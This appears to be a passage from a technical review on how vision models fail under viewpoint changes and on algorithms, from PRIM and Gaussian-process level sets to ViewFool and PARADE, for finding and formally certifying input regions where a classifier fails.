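Newer image classifiers recognise objects from many more angles. Ollikka and colleagues cite an error rate of 14.5% on random orientations for a large version of EfficientNet, while InceptionV3 misclassified about 97% of poses in the tests by Alcorn and colleagues. The gap overstates the progress, because the older test also moved objects off-centre and far from the camera. *RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks that use differentiable rendering, reports a smaller improvement from the ViewFool study, in which the newer network ViT-B/16 resisted attacks on viewpoint better than ResNet-50.

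When objects were turned 10 degrees from their usual pose, the five vision networks that Ollikka and colleagues tested chose the correct one of two labels 91% to 100% of the time. Over larger rotations, they averaged 67.1%. Accuracy varied much more among models that handle both images and text. Gemini 1.5 Flash nearly matched people, as described earlier, but GPT-4o scored 84.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 62.5%.

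Those models date from 2024, but later tests also found weaknesses. *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 vision-language models on objects that varied in position, size and orientation. Even advanced models did much worse than expected at simply recognising the object. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (December 2025) compared networks that turn images into features for other models, measuring how well they could pick out objects as the viewpoint moved away from the reference views. DINOv3, DINOv2, DINO and CLIP held up best, while SigLIP2 and TIPS got much worse at extreme viewpoints.

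Deliberate searches produce larger drops in accuracy than random changes usually do. *AdvDreamer Unveils* (2024) describes a search for three-dimensional changes that cause errors when applied to ordinary photographs. Two CLIP models classified 85% and 91% of the original images correctly, but between 30% and 54% of the altered ones. The search optimised the images against other models, so these failures did not depend on access to the CLIP models' gradients.

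Recognising a place from a new angle is harder still. In *4MT-VLM*, Frey (2026) adapted a clinical test of spatial memory in which the subject studies a computer-generated landscape and then picks it out from four candidates. The colours and textures always change, and the viewpoint changes in most trials. GPT-5.6 Luna was right every time when the viewpoint stayed the same, but only 31% of the time when it changed by 45 degrees or more, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 65% to 39%, while a human observer fell only from 100% to 82%.

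Across all 16 models, accuracy was lowest at a rotation of 135 degrees, where it was 15%, and rose to 23% at 180 degrees. Accuracy below chance suggests that the models were following a misleading rule rather than guessing, and Frey suspects that they match candidates against something like a mirror image of the original. Larger models were not better at the rotated trials. Between the versions of Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion and 72 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 30% to 75% without rotation but fell from 29% to 20% with it. But when Frey replaced the wrong candidates with landscapes that differed more from the right one, Gemini 3.8 Flash got 85% of the rotated trials right and GPT-5.6 Luna got 55%.

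Robot control shows the clearest recent progress. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) introduced a benchmark of about 10,000 simulated tasks in which the camera, the lighting or another condition differs from the training setup. The drop from over 90% to below 30% mentioned at the start comes from this paper. *RoboSeed* (2026) and *E0.5* (2026) give results for newer models, again without extra training on the changed conditions.

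| Model | Results from | Success with camera moved | Success with lighting changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | *LIBERO-Plus* | 0.8% | 8.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | *LIBERO-Plus* | 56.4% | 88.7% |
| ABot-M0 | *RoboSeed* | 65.7% | 94.9% |
| E0.5 | *E0.5* | 84.4% | 98.5% |

Moving the camera reduced performance more than changing the lighting in every case, though this partly depends on how large the benchmark's designers made each change. The figures are averages over a fixed set of camera positions, so they don't show whether the remaining failures are clustered or scattered.

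Training on several viewpoints helps further. Huang (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, rendered each simulated scene from two cameras and trained a model to output the same action for both views. The model succeeded in 87.2% of tasks with a moved camera, compared with 79.8% for a model trained on the same image pairs without this requirement. When the training pairs covered only part of the range of camera positions, the model also improved outside that part, most of all for changes in azimuth.

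## Finding regions from outputs alone

Growing a box from its corners becomes impractical at around 20 inputs, where each step takes over a million evaluations. Other methods also need only the model's outputs but spread their evaluations differently, and some can handle many inputs. Several use gradients with respect to the region's parameters, or gradients of a faster substitute for the model, so they don't need the model's own gradients.

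### Peeling a sample

*Bump hunting in high-dimensional data* (Friedman and Fisher, 1999) introduced the patient rule induction method (PRIM) to find regions where an output is much larger or smaller than average. The tester first evaluates f at a random sample of inputs. PRIM then starts with the whole input space and cuts it down using only those results.

1. Start with a box that contains every sampled point.
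2. For each input, consider two cuts. One removes the 5% of points with the lowest values of that input, and the other removes the 5% with the highest.
3. Make the cut that leaves the highest mean score in the box.
4. Repeat until the box contains some minimum share of the points.
5. Expand the box again by adding thin slices to its sides, as long as the mean does not fall.

The method is called "patient" because each cut is small. Each one removes 5% of the remaining points, so a fraction 0.95^L is left after L cuts, and it takes 45 cuts to get down to about 10% (0.95^45 ≈ 0.099). A decision tree that halves the data at each split reaches that size in three or four splits, so a single bad split does far more damage.

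Take the test profile, with its plateau from −20 to 20 degrees, and suppose the tester samples 1,000 angles evenly from the full circle. The early cuts remove only zeros, and the box closes in on the plateau from both sides:

| Cuts | Points left | Width of box (degrees) | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 360 | 0.14 |
| 35 | 166 | 60 | 0.84 |
| 39 | 135 | 49 | 0.96 |
| 43 | 110 | 40 | 1.00 |
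| 45 | 99 | 36 | 1.00 |

The last two cuts remove good angles without raising the mean, and the expansion step puts most of them back. One run therefore gives a series of boxes, and the tester can choose between size and purity after seeing the options. With the objectives discussed earlier, the tester has to run a new search for each value of λ or c.

With 20 inputs, PRIM has 40 possible cuts at each step, and comparing them takes no new evaluations. But the sample has to contain enough points from the region, so PRIM suits regions that depend on a few inputs, even if the model has many. If a region limits three of the 20 inputs to half their range, it contains one point in eight, which is plenty. If it limits all 20 to half their range, it contains about one in a million, and a sample of 10,000 would almost certainly miss it.

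PRIM can fail when there are several peaks. Suppose the score is 1 from −20 to 20 and from 100 to 140, and 0 everywhere else. Peeling removes the zeros on the outside and leaves a box from −20 to 140, half of which is the valley between the peaks. Its mean is 0.5, and any further cut removes points that score 1 and lowers the mean. If the search stops when no cut raises the mean, as in the version that *Subgroup Discovery with the Cox Model* (2025) describes, it returns this box. If it continues and always cuts on the left when there is a tie, the mean drops to about 0.34 before it rises again, and the box ends up on the right-hand peak. To find more regions, the tester can remove the points in the first box and run PRIM again, but this doesn't fix a first box that spans a valley.

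Díaz-Pachón, Dazard and Rao (2014) describe a remedy in *Unsupervised Bump Hunting Using Principal Components*. A decision tree first divides the space into parts with at most one peak each, and PRIM then searches each part. They also note that PRIM does badly with strongly correlated inputs or a lot of background noise, and they rotate the axes to line up with the correlations. The rotation helps with collected data, but it would not help with camera angles that the tester samples evenly and independently. Those angles have no correlations to line up with, even if the model fails along a diagonal.

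Another remedy is to keep the box around a starting point, as Hamdi and Ghanem do. *Interpretable Regional Descriptors* (2023) adapts PRIM this way to explain a model's prediction for one input. No cut may remove that input, and peeling continues until every sampled point in the box has a prediction in the desired range. The box then expands for as long as this remains true. With two peaks and a start at 0, peeling might leave only the angles from 0 to 20, but expansion would then extend the box back to about −20. The goal is for every point in the box to have a prediction in the desired range, but the method can check only the sampled points.

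### Searching a cheap substitute

PRIM becomes unreliable when each evaluation takes a lot of computation and the sample is small, because the slices it compares then contain too few points (Arzamasov and Böhm, 2019, *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction*). With 400 evaluations, 30 cuts leave 86 points, so the next slice contains about four. If half of the inputs in that slice are failures, the failure rate measured from four random points has a standard error of 0.25. The choice of the next cut then depends largely on chance, and a second sample would give a different box.

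Their method, REDS, trains a random forest on the 400 results. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. The forest then labels many new random inputs, and PRIM peels those instead of the original 400. With 100,000 labels, the slice after 30 cuts contains over 1,000 points, and the standard error falls to about 0.015. The forest's errors remain, but in this example REDS does better as long as its estimate for the slice is typically off by less than 0.25. Arzamasov and Böhm tested the method on simulations of an electrical grid and on 32 mathematical functions. On average, REDS needed 75% fewer simulation runs than PRIM for results of the same quality.

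This saving matters when a simulation takes an hour, but an image classifier can often score 100,000 inputs in minutes. The tester can then give PRIM the real scores instead of the forest's predictions. A forest trained on a few hundred points could easily miss a small semantic trap.

REDS chooses all of its evaluations in advance. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) describes PRIM and decision trees as the traditional tools for this work, and adaptive sampling, which uses earlier results to decide where to evaluate next, as a promising improvement. Level-set estimation samples adaptively and aims to find the whole level set, meaning every input where f is above a threshold c. It needs no starting point, and the set can have any shape.

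Gotovos and colleagues (2013), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*, use a Gaussian process as the substitute. This is a statistical model that assumes nearby inputs have similar outputs. From the evaluations so far, it gives every other input a predicted score m and a standard deviation σ. If the whole confidence interval around m lies above c, the algorithm classifies the input as above the threshold, and if the interval lies below c, as below. It next evaluates the input whose classification is most ambiguous. In a simpler rule from 2005, called straddle, this is the input with the highest value of

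1.96σ − |m − c|.

With c = 0.9, the search might compare three camera angles. The first has a predicted score of 0.88 with σ = 0.05, giving 0.098 − 0.02 = 0.078. The second has a predicted score of 0.9 with σ = 0.01, giving 0.02. The third has a predicted score of 0.6 with σ = 0.1, giving −0.10, because even the top of its interval is below 0.9. The search evaluates the first angle, whose prediction is both close to the threshold and uncertain.

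Gotovos and colleagues prove that with high probability their algorithm classifies every input correctly, apart from those within a margin ε of the threshold. The proof requires wider intervals than straddle uses. With 10,000 candidate inputs and a 5% chance of error, the multiplier at the hundredth evaluation is 6.6 instead of 1.96. For a common type of Gaussian process, the number of evaluations T has to satisfy

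T / (log T)^(d+2) ≥ C/ε²,

where d is the number of inputs and C is a constant for the given setting. Halving ε therefore takes at least four times as many evaluations. Each extra input multiplies the requirement by roughly log T, or about 9 at 10,000 evaluations, even if C stays the same. The proof also assumes that f really behaves like a sample from the chosen Gaussian process, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

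Gaussian processes handle noisy outputs well because they include the noise in their estimates. Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018) use them to look for the largest region where f exceeds the threshold with high probability. They choose each evaluation to maximise the expected volume of the region identified, which is closer to a tester's aim than classifying both sides of the threshold equally well. *Evaluating Gaussian Process Metamodels and Sequential Designs for Noisy Level Set Estimation* (2018) compares several Gaussian process methods on test problems with one to six inputs, a typical range for these methods.

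Sudden jumps are harder. Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026), in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, point out that a smooth Gaussian process blurs a jump and puts the boundary in the wrong place. If f jumps from 0.2 to 0.95, there may be no input where f equals 0.9. A tester who sees only final labels always has this problem, because f is either 0 or 1.

Betti and colleagues predict only whether f is above or below the threshold, using a support vector machine, a classifier that works well with little data. They sample many points along the classifier's current boundary, choose a well-spread subset, and run the simulation there. They move along the boundary using the gradient of the support vector machine, which has a simple formula, and need only the outputs of the simulation. Their method often needed fewer simulation runs than other adaptive classifiers,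 especially when the boundary was strongly curved or there were more inputs. They assume the outputs have no noise and leave noisy outputs to future work.

### Learning a distribution instead of a box

A region can also be a probability distribution that gives most of its weight to failing inputs. ViewFool, a 2022 method for attacking image classifiers, learns such a distribution over camera viewpoints. Ruan, Dong and colleagues extended it to GMVFool in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023). Both methods build a neural model of an object from ordinary photographs and use it to render the object from new viewpoints, so they don't need a 3D model of its shape. A viewpoint v has six parameters, three for the camera's rotation and three for its position.

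The search looks for the distribution p that maximises

E[L(v)] + λH(p).

L(v) is the classifier's loss at viewpoint v, usually the negative logarithm of the score for the correct class. The first term is the average loss over viewpoints drawn from p. Maximizing this term alone would concentrate p on the single worst viewpoint. The entropy H measures how spread out p is. If p is uniform over a box, H is the logarithm of the box's volume, so λH rewards larger boxes.

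Ruan and colleagues set λ to 0.01, which makes the search strict about purity. Doubling the spread of a distribution in all six parameters adds 6 × ln 2, or about 4.2, to the entropy, which lowers the loss by 0.042. The expansion therefore reduces the total loss only if the score for the correct class typically rises by less than about 4%, for example from 0.0100 to 0.0104.

ViewFool uses a single normal distribution with a mean μ and a spread σ for each parameter. To keep viewpoints inside the allowed range, it draws an unlimited value μ + σr, where r is standard normal noise, and squashes it with the function tanh. The updates for one parameter are proportional to the averages, over many draws, of

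for μ: Lσr − 2λ tanh(μ + σr),

for σ: Lσ(r² − 1)/2 + λ(1/σ − 2r tanh(μ + σr)).

The first formula moves the mean towards the side where viewpoints give larger losses. In the second formula, large losses more than one σ from the mean widen the distribution, and large losses close to the mean narrow it. The term λ/σ grows as the distribution narrows, which keeps the distribution from shrinking to a point. Otherwise the procedure resembles CMA-ES.

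These formulas use the loss but not its gradient. Ruan and colleagues could have used the model's gradients because the renderer is differentiable, but rendering a full image that way takes a lot of memory, so they estimated each update from 100 sampled viewpoints. Gradients would have made each estimate less noisy, but they would not have changed the objective or, therefore, the best distribution. Ruan and colleagues did not test how many evaluations gradients would have saved.

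Ruan and colleagues found that the loss often has several peaks, and a single normal distribution covers only one. GMVFool therefore uses a weighted mixture of normal distributions. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against four classifiers.

| Method | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B0 | DeiT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 64% | 79% | 32% | 20% |
| ViewFool | 92% | 96% | 80% | 74% |
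| GMVFool, five components | 92% | 96% | 79% | 70% |

On ResNet-50, GMVFool raised the entropy from −10.14 to −0.69 without lowering the success rate. This increase corresponds to almost five times the spread in each of the six parameters. Using five components instead of one can add at most ln 5, or about 1.6, so most of the increase must come from wider components. On Swin-B, the wider distribution reduced the success rate by almost four percentage points.

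Ruan and colleagues then used these distributions in viewpoint-invariant adversarial training (VIAT), which alternates between finding distributions of bad viewpoints with GMVFool and training the classifier on images drawn from them. Objects of the same type, such as different sofas, had very similar failing regions, so VIAT often uses a distribution from another object in the category. It also updates the distribution of only one object per category in each round. An extended version, *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), reports that GMVFool is 160 times faster than ViewFool.

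VIAT raised ResNet-50's accuracy on GMVFool's viewpoints from 9% to 60%, while training on random viewpoints raised it only to 34%. ViT-B/16's accuracy rose from 29% to 83% with VIAT and to 67% with random viewpoints. Accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed. The test objects were new to the networks, so this result is better than that of Alcorn and colleagues, whose retrained network still failed on most new objects. Training with ViewFool's narrower distributions worked almost as well as VIAT, giving 59% for ResNet-50 and 82% for ViT-B/16. The gains on real photographs were much smaller. On ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects in unusual positions, ResNet-50's accuracy rose only from 35.9% to 37.4%.

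### Fitting a soft box by gradient descent

With a fixed sample, a hard-edged box gives gradient descent nothing to follow. If a bound moves slightly, usually no sampled point enters or leaves the box, and the objective stays the same. SyFlow, a method for finding unusual subgroups in data, gets around this by giving each point a degree of membership between 0 and 1. For one input x and bounds a and b, the membership is

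π = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − a)/t) + e^(−(b − x)/t)).

This is close to 1 well inside the box, about 0.5 at a bound, and close to 0 well outside. The temperature t controls how gradual the edge is. With several inputs, SyFlow combines the memberships with a weighted harmonic mean, which is low if any of them is low. For example, two equally weighted inputs with memberships of 1 and 0.01 give 0.02. A weight of zero removes an input from the description.

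The soft box works with the threshold objective from earlier. If s_i is the membership of sampled point i and f_i is its recorded score, the search maximises the sum of s_i(f_i − c). The slope with respect to the upper bound b is

Σ (f_i − c) × ∂s_i/∂b.

Each f_i is a fixed number from the sample, so only the memberships change with the bound, and the slope of f doesn't appear in this gradient. The gradient gives the effect of moving the edge of the region, whereas the model's gradient gives the effect of moving an input. A search can therefore move the bounds without the model's gradient, as Hamdi and Ghanem's black-box version does.

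The temperature determines which points influence a bound. With a bound of b = 20 and a temperature of t = 5, a point at 30 has about 40% as much influence as a point at 20. With t = 1, it has less than 0.02% as much. SyFlow starts with a high temperature so that distant points can influence the bounds, then gradually lowers it until the box's edges are sharp.

*Differential Subgroup Discovery* (Xu and Vreeken, 2026) uses this soft box in a method called DiffSub, which looks for a region where two groups have very different outcomes. Its objective rewards the difference and the region's size, and penalises variation within the region that depends on the other inputs. One test compared the errors of two models that predict people's income. DiffSub found a region, people without a PhD who had capital gains between $2,609 and $95,725, where logistic regression was wrong 20% of the time and gradient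 boosting 3%.

Gradient boosting typically adds up many decision trees, so its output changes in steps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Gradient ascent on the model's input would therefore fail, but gradient descent on the region's bounds worked well.

In tests with simulated data, DiffSub stayed accurate as Xu and Vreeken added irrelevant inputs. Its running time grows linearly with the number of inputs and quadratically with the number of points. With five inputs and 10,000 points, it takes about two minutes. It finds one region at a time, and like any gradient method, it can stop at a local optimum.

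Exact search avoids local optima. *Using Constraints to Discover Sparse and Alternative Subgroup Descriptions* (2024) lists several exhaustive algorithms, including SD-Map and BSD. However, the number of candidate boxes grows quickly with the number of inputs. If each input takes 100 different values in the sample, there are 5,050 possible intervals per input, which makes 25 million boxes with two inputs and 3 × 10^18 with five. Exhaustive algorithms therefore skip families of boxes that can't beat the best one so far, or group the values coarsely.

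Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold*, prove a theorem that narrows the search. They assume that the input space divides into a limited number of pieces and the output has the same distribution throughout each piece. The region of a given minimum size whose outputs differ most from the overall distribution then consists of whole pieces plus at most part of one other. If it contained parts of two pieces, exchanging some of one for the same amount of the other would leave the region no worse in at least one direction.

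Choosing the best combination of pieces is still NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Yang and colleagues therefore choose greedily, and their search may miss the best combination even though their theorem is exact. The problem is hard because they accept deviations in any direction, and a piece with unusually high outputs can cancel one with unusually low outputs. It is easier for a tester who wants only a high mean, because taking the pieces in order from the highest mean down gives the best region of any chosen size.

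Yang and colleagues compared their method with SyFlow and three others on 19 datasets, using five minimum region sizes for each. Their method came first in 78 of the 95 comparisons, with an average rank of 1.25, compared with about 3.1 for SyFlow. This doesn't show that gradient descent on the bounds works badly, because SyFlow was limited to a single box while the new method could combine several. SyFlow also aims for one particular balance of size and deviation, and they did not retune it for each minimum size. When its region was too small, they gave it a score of zero.

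### Choosing a method

For a fast model with one or two inputs, a grid is still the simplest choice. With more inputs, the best method depends mostly on how many evaluations the tester can run. Gaussian processes get the most information from each evaluation, but the time needed to fit them grows with the cube of the number of evaluations, so they suit a few hundred slow simulations better than a million fast ones. PRIM and the soft box need a large sample, which the tester can evaluate in parallel and reuse with a different threshold.

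Noise matters most for small regions and for methods that compare many candidates. Yang and colleagues simulated a real subgroup and a larger one with no real difference, and scored each by its size times its apparent deviation. With 30 points in the real subgroup, the false one scored higher more than 20% of the time. An exhaustive search over millions of boxes creates many more opportunities for a false region to score highest by chance.

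None of these studies compares all the methods on the same model, so the table is a judgment based on how each method works and on separate tests.

| Method | Inputs | Evaluations of the model | Noisy outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRIM | Many, if the region limits only a few | Thousands, all at once | Fine if each slice contains enough points |
| REDS | As for PRIM | Hundreds, all at once | The forest smooths out noise, but also small traps |
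| Gaussian-process level sets | Up to about six | Tens to hundreds, chosen one by one or in batches | Handled explicitly |
| Support vector machine boundary | Somewhat more, and copes with jumps | Tens to hundreds, in batches | Not designed for them |
| GMVFool | Six in the tests | About 5,000 per object | Averages over many samples |
| Soft box | Many | Thousands, all at once | Averages over many samples |
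| Exhaustive search | Few, or coarsely grouped | Thousands, all at once | Most likely to pick a region by chance |

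## Checking that the whole region is extreme

A search evaluates the model at only some of the inputs in the region it returns, and a corners-only search may never evaluate the interior. The tester therefore has to check the region for exceptions, which are inputs where the output is not extreme. In an adversarial region, for example, an exception is an image that the model classifies correctly. The tester can show that exceptions are rare by sampling the region at random, but needs a proof to rule them out.

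### What random samples can show

Suppose a tester draws 300 inputs uniformly at random from a box and finds no exceptions. If exceptions filled 1% of the box, the chance of missing them all would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that exceptions fill less than about 1% of the box. If n samples contain no exceptions, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 samples. Three exceptions among 300 samples would give a limit of about 2.6%.

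These limits are the same whether the model has two inputs or 2,000, and the tester needs only the model's outputs. The tester can also use the same samples to check Hamdi and Ghanem's condition on the mean. For example, if the scores have a variance of 0.0475, 300 samples are enough to estimate their mean to within about 0.025.

The samples have to be new, because a box fitted to earlier samples will look better on those than it really is. Repeated testing also makes a pass less reliable. Among 20 boxes that each contain 1% exceptions, about one will pass a 300-sample test by luck. A tester who keeps shrinking a box until it passes should therefore check it on a final, larger sample.

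A limit on the share of exceptions doesn't show where they are. They could all lie in one corner, which could be wide if there are many inputs. A corner that takes up 1% of the box is a tenth as wide as the box in each direction with two inputs, but 79% as wide with 20.

### Regions that pass on average

Dimitrov and colleagues showed how uneven such regions can be. They took images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and looked for ranges of rotation, scaling and shearing that made a network misclassify them. For comparison with their own method, they adapted an earlier one that adjusts the bounds of a box by gradient ascent and checks the box only on samples. They accepted a box if the network misclassified at least 90% of the sampled images. This produced 24 regions, in which the network misclassified an average of 95.5% of images.

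They then examined the corner of each region closest to the undistorted image, taking a tenth of the region's width in each direction. In 14 of the 24 corners, the network misclassified fewer than half of the images, and in nine of these it misclassified none. Each corner makes up only a thousandth of its region, so 300 samples from the whole region would miss it 74% of the time. A few samples from the corner would have exposed the problem.

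These exceptions take up little of the region's volume, but they matter because they occur at its mildest distortions, which may well be the most common in practice.

If a box has three inputs, a tester can sample each of its eight corners separately, but a box with 20 inputs has over a million corners. A tester with gradients can instead run projected gradient ascent inside the box to look for an input where the output isn't extreme. If the search finds none, there may still be some it didn't reach.

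### Proving a statement about every input

A proof has to cover infinitely many inputs with a finite calculation. The usual approach is to replace the network with a linear function that is never higher than the network's output in the box. If the linear function is positive throughout the box, the network's output is too.

Most of these proofs concern networks built from ReLU neurons. Such a neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z). Over the whole box, suppose z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the output is simply z, and if u is at most 0, the output is 0. Otherwise, the output bends at zero, and the proof encloses it between two straight lines:

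αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

A neuron with z between −1 and 3 outputs 0 at z = 0, but the upper line there is at 0.75. If a smaller box narrows the range to between −0.5 and 1.5, the gap at zero shrinks to 0.375. If z stays between 0.5 and 1.5, the neuron is linear over the whole range and the gap disappears. Proofs therefore become more precise as the box shrinks.

By combining these lines layer by layer, the verifier, the program that attempts the proof, gets a lower bound on the whole network:

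L(x) = a·x + b ≤ margin(x) for every x in the box.

For an adversarial region, the margin is the network's raw output for a chosen wrong category minus its raw output for another category. Each other category has its own margin, with its own linear lower bound L, and all of these bounds must be positive throughout the region. The minimum of L over a box is easy to find, because L is smallest when each input with a positive slope is at its lower limit and each input with a negative slope is at its upper limit.

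For example, let two inputs each run from 0 to 10, and suppose the verifier returns

L = 2 − 0.3x₁ + 0.1x₂.

L has its minimum of −1 at x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 0, so the proof fails. The box may still contain no exceptions, because the true margin may be well above L.

A positive margin proves only which category ranks first. To prove that its score is also high, the tester can require a larger margin. With ten categories and a softmax, a margin of at least ln 81 (about 4.4) over every other category guarantees a score of at least 0.9.

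Calculating L requires the network's weights, so a customer who sees only outputs can't produce such a proof. Gradients at individual inputs aren't enough either, because each describes the network only near that input, and L has to hold across the whole box.

### Shrinking a box until the proof succeeds

Dimitrov and colleagues' own method, PARADE, starts with a box that is too large and uses failed proofs to decide where to cut it.

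1. Collect many inputs that the network misclassifies as the chosen wrong category, and fit a box around them.
2. Run the verifier to get L and its minimum over the box, e. If e is at least 0, the whole box is adversarial and the method stops.
3. Otherwise, choose a tolerance p = c × |e|, where c is a number between 0 and 1. Shrink the box as little as possible, so that L is at least −p everywhere in it.
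4. Return to step 2 with the smaller box. Once p is very small, set it to 0 so that the method finishes.

In the example, e is −1. With c = 0.65, the new minimum must be at least −0.65, so it has to rise by 0.35. Lowering the upper bound of x₁ by 1 raises the minimum by 0.3, while raising the lower bound of x₂ by 1 raises it by only 0.1. The smallest sufficient cut is therefore to lower the upper bound of x₁ by 1.17, leaving an 8.83 by 10 box with an area of 88. Uniform shrinking, which moves every bound inwards by the same amount, would leave an 8.25 by 8.25 box with an area of 68.

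With c = 0, the first cut would leave a box of 6.67 by 10, and L already proves that every input in that box is adversarial. But this L was computed for the larger box, so it is looser than necessary. Cutting less and running the verifier again on the smaller box may prove a larger region. On one MNIST task with 46 starting boxes, PARADE succeeded on 25 with c = 0.45, 42 with c = 0.65 and 44 with c = 0.85. The average times were 264, 441 and 871 seconds, respectively.

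If the verifier's bounds never get looser on a smaller box, each round leaves at most a fraction c of the previous shortfall. With c = 0.65, at most 12% of the initial shortfall remains after five rounds. Common verifiers don't always meet this condition, but Dimitrov and colleagues find that they usually do.

### Sum of widths or volume

The best way to measure size in step 3 depends on the number of inputs. For changes to pixels, PARADE maximises the sum of the box's widths. This sum and the limit on L are both linear in the bounds, so linear programming finds the best cut quickly, even with thousands of inputs. The cut may restrict a few pixels to a single value each so that the others can keep a wide range. This does little harm, because the region can still contain an enormous number of images.

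With three or four geometric inputs, narrowing one to a single value would be much worse. A region that allows only one exact rotation has no volume, however much scaling it allows. For geometric changes, PARADE therefore maximises the logarithm of the volume, which is the sum of the logarithms of the widths. This sum falls without limit as any width approaches zero, so it favours boxes with reasonably balanced widths. For example, boxes of 10 by 0 and 5 by 5 have the same total width, but areas of 0 and 25.

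The logarithm makes the problem nonlinear, so PARADE uses projected gradient ascent from 50 or 500 starting boxes and keeps the best result. This gradient is with respect to the box's bounds. PARADE uses the network's gradients only in step 1, where it collects 5,000 failing images for each pixel region with two gradient-based attacks. For geometric changes, it collects failing images by random sampling, with 15,000 samples for three inputs and 50,000 for four.

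One could more directly differentiate the verifier's result with respect to the bounds and follow that gradient, but this would require very small steps, as noted earlier, and a new verifier run for each step. PARADE needs only one run per round. It can also work with verifiers that are not differentiable, including DeepG, which it uses for geometric changes.

### How large the proved regions are

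Dimitrov and colleagues compared PARADE with uniform shrinking on five networks and 194 starting boxes. A method succeeded if it proved a region containing more than 1,000 images. PARADE failed on one box and uniform shrinking on 53. On ConvBig, the largest network, which classifies the small photographs of CIFAR-10, PARADE succeeded on all 36 boxes and uniform shrinking on 26. The median region contained 10^573 images with PARADE and 10^380 with uniform shrinking.

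These regions are narrow, even though they contain so many images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If each value has 256 possible levels, a region of 10^573 images has a geometric average of only 1.54 levels per value, and a region of 10^380 has 1.33. The attacks could move each value by about two levels in either direction, which allows five levels per value and about 10^2147 images. PARADE's regions are clearly larger than the other method's, but the regions that either method proves cover only a tiny part of the space the attacks could search.

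For geometric changes, the comparison method split the starting box into many pieces and tried to prove each one without shrinking it. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network with rotation, scaling and shearing, it succeeded on one of 29 boxes, while PARADE succeeded on all 29 in less time. On the MNIST task with the uneven corners, PARADE proved 44 regions, so none of them can contain an exception, even in a corner.

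A box is also a restrictive shape for a failing region. Dimitrov describes an optional final step that starts again from the original box and cuts it with slanted planes, keeping everything that PARADE has already proved. On ConvBig, this step increased the average time from 404 to 610 seconds. The resulting regions contained somewhere between 10^573 and 10^654 images. The figure is a range because an exact count would take too much computation.

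### Following the gradient of a proof

In *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019) differentiate through the verifier to search for the largest box around a correctly classified image in which the network provably gives the same answer. The box extends ε_j in both directions from the value of pixel j, and ε_j can differ between pixels. They maximise the sum of log ε_j while requiring the lower bound on the correct category's raw output to exceed the upper bound on every other category's.

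Both bounds are differentiable functions of the widths, so backpropagation gives their derivatives with respect to every ε_j. Liu and colleagues turn the condition into an adjustable penalty and follow the gradient of the combined objective. If they still can't prove that the final box meets the condition, they shrink it by 1% at a time until they can.

On ordinary MNIST networks, the average width was 13% to 18% larger than in the best box with equal widths. With 784 pixels, an 18% increase in average width multiplies the volume by about 10^57. On networks trained on attacked images, the average width was 2.4 to 2.8 times as large as in the equal-width box. Liu and colleagues suggest that these networks rely on fewer pixels, so the box can extend far in the other directions.

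Dimitrov and colleagues adapted this method to adversarial regions and compared it with PARADE on a new MNIST network. Both methods started from the same boxes and took about 200 seconds. PARADE, which repeatedly solves a simpler problem, proved all 84 regions, with a median size of 10^184 images. The adapted method, which follows the verifier's gradient, proved 76, with a median size of 10^46. The difference may not be due to gradients alone, because Liu and colleagues designed their method for a different purpose and the two methods differ in other ways.

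### Approximating the whole failing set

PARADE proves that every input in one box fails, but a tester may want to find all the failing inputs in a larger box. The set of all inputs that produce a given kind of output is called the preimage of that output. For a ReLU network, one can in principle find the preimage exactly by listing every combination of on and off neurons, since the network is linear within each combination. But even 20 neurons have about a million possible combinations.

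Other methods face this difficulty too, because even deciding whether a ReLU network has any failing input in a box is NP-complete. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) show that counting the failing inputs is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem. They therefore propose a randomised method that estimates the count, with a provable bound on the probable error.

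*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) approximates the preimage from inside and outside, using the same kind of linear bounds as PARADE. Every input where the lower bound is positive belongs to the preimage, and every input where the upper bound is negative lies outside it. In the earlier example, the lower bound L is positive over 83% of the original box, so a single run of the verifier proves that this part belongs to the preimage. PARADE with c = 0 would keep 67%, because it has to cut the same area down to a smaller box.

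To settle the rest, PREMAP splits the box, either at a value of one input or by whether one neuron is on or off. It then computes tighter bounds for each part and repeats. The tester can stop at any time and still have a valid inner region, made up of separate flat-sided pieces. Every point in these pieces is proved to lie in the true preimage, but the tests use sampling to estimate how much of the preimage the pieces cover.

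In a toy parking task with two inputs and 20 neurons, an exact method took about 53 minutes, while PREMAP took 1.1 seconds to find an inner approximation that covered 94.5% of the preimage. On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues used a network with six layers of 100 neurons and aimed to cover 75% of the noisy images that the network classified correctly. With noise of up to 0.07 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, this took 40 pieces and 29 seconds. With noise of up to 0.09, it took 563 pieces and 366 seconds.

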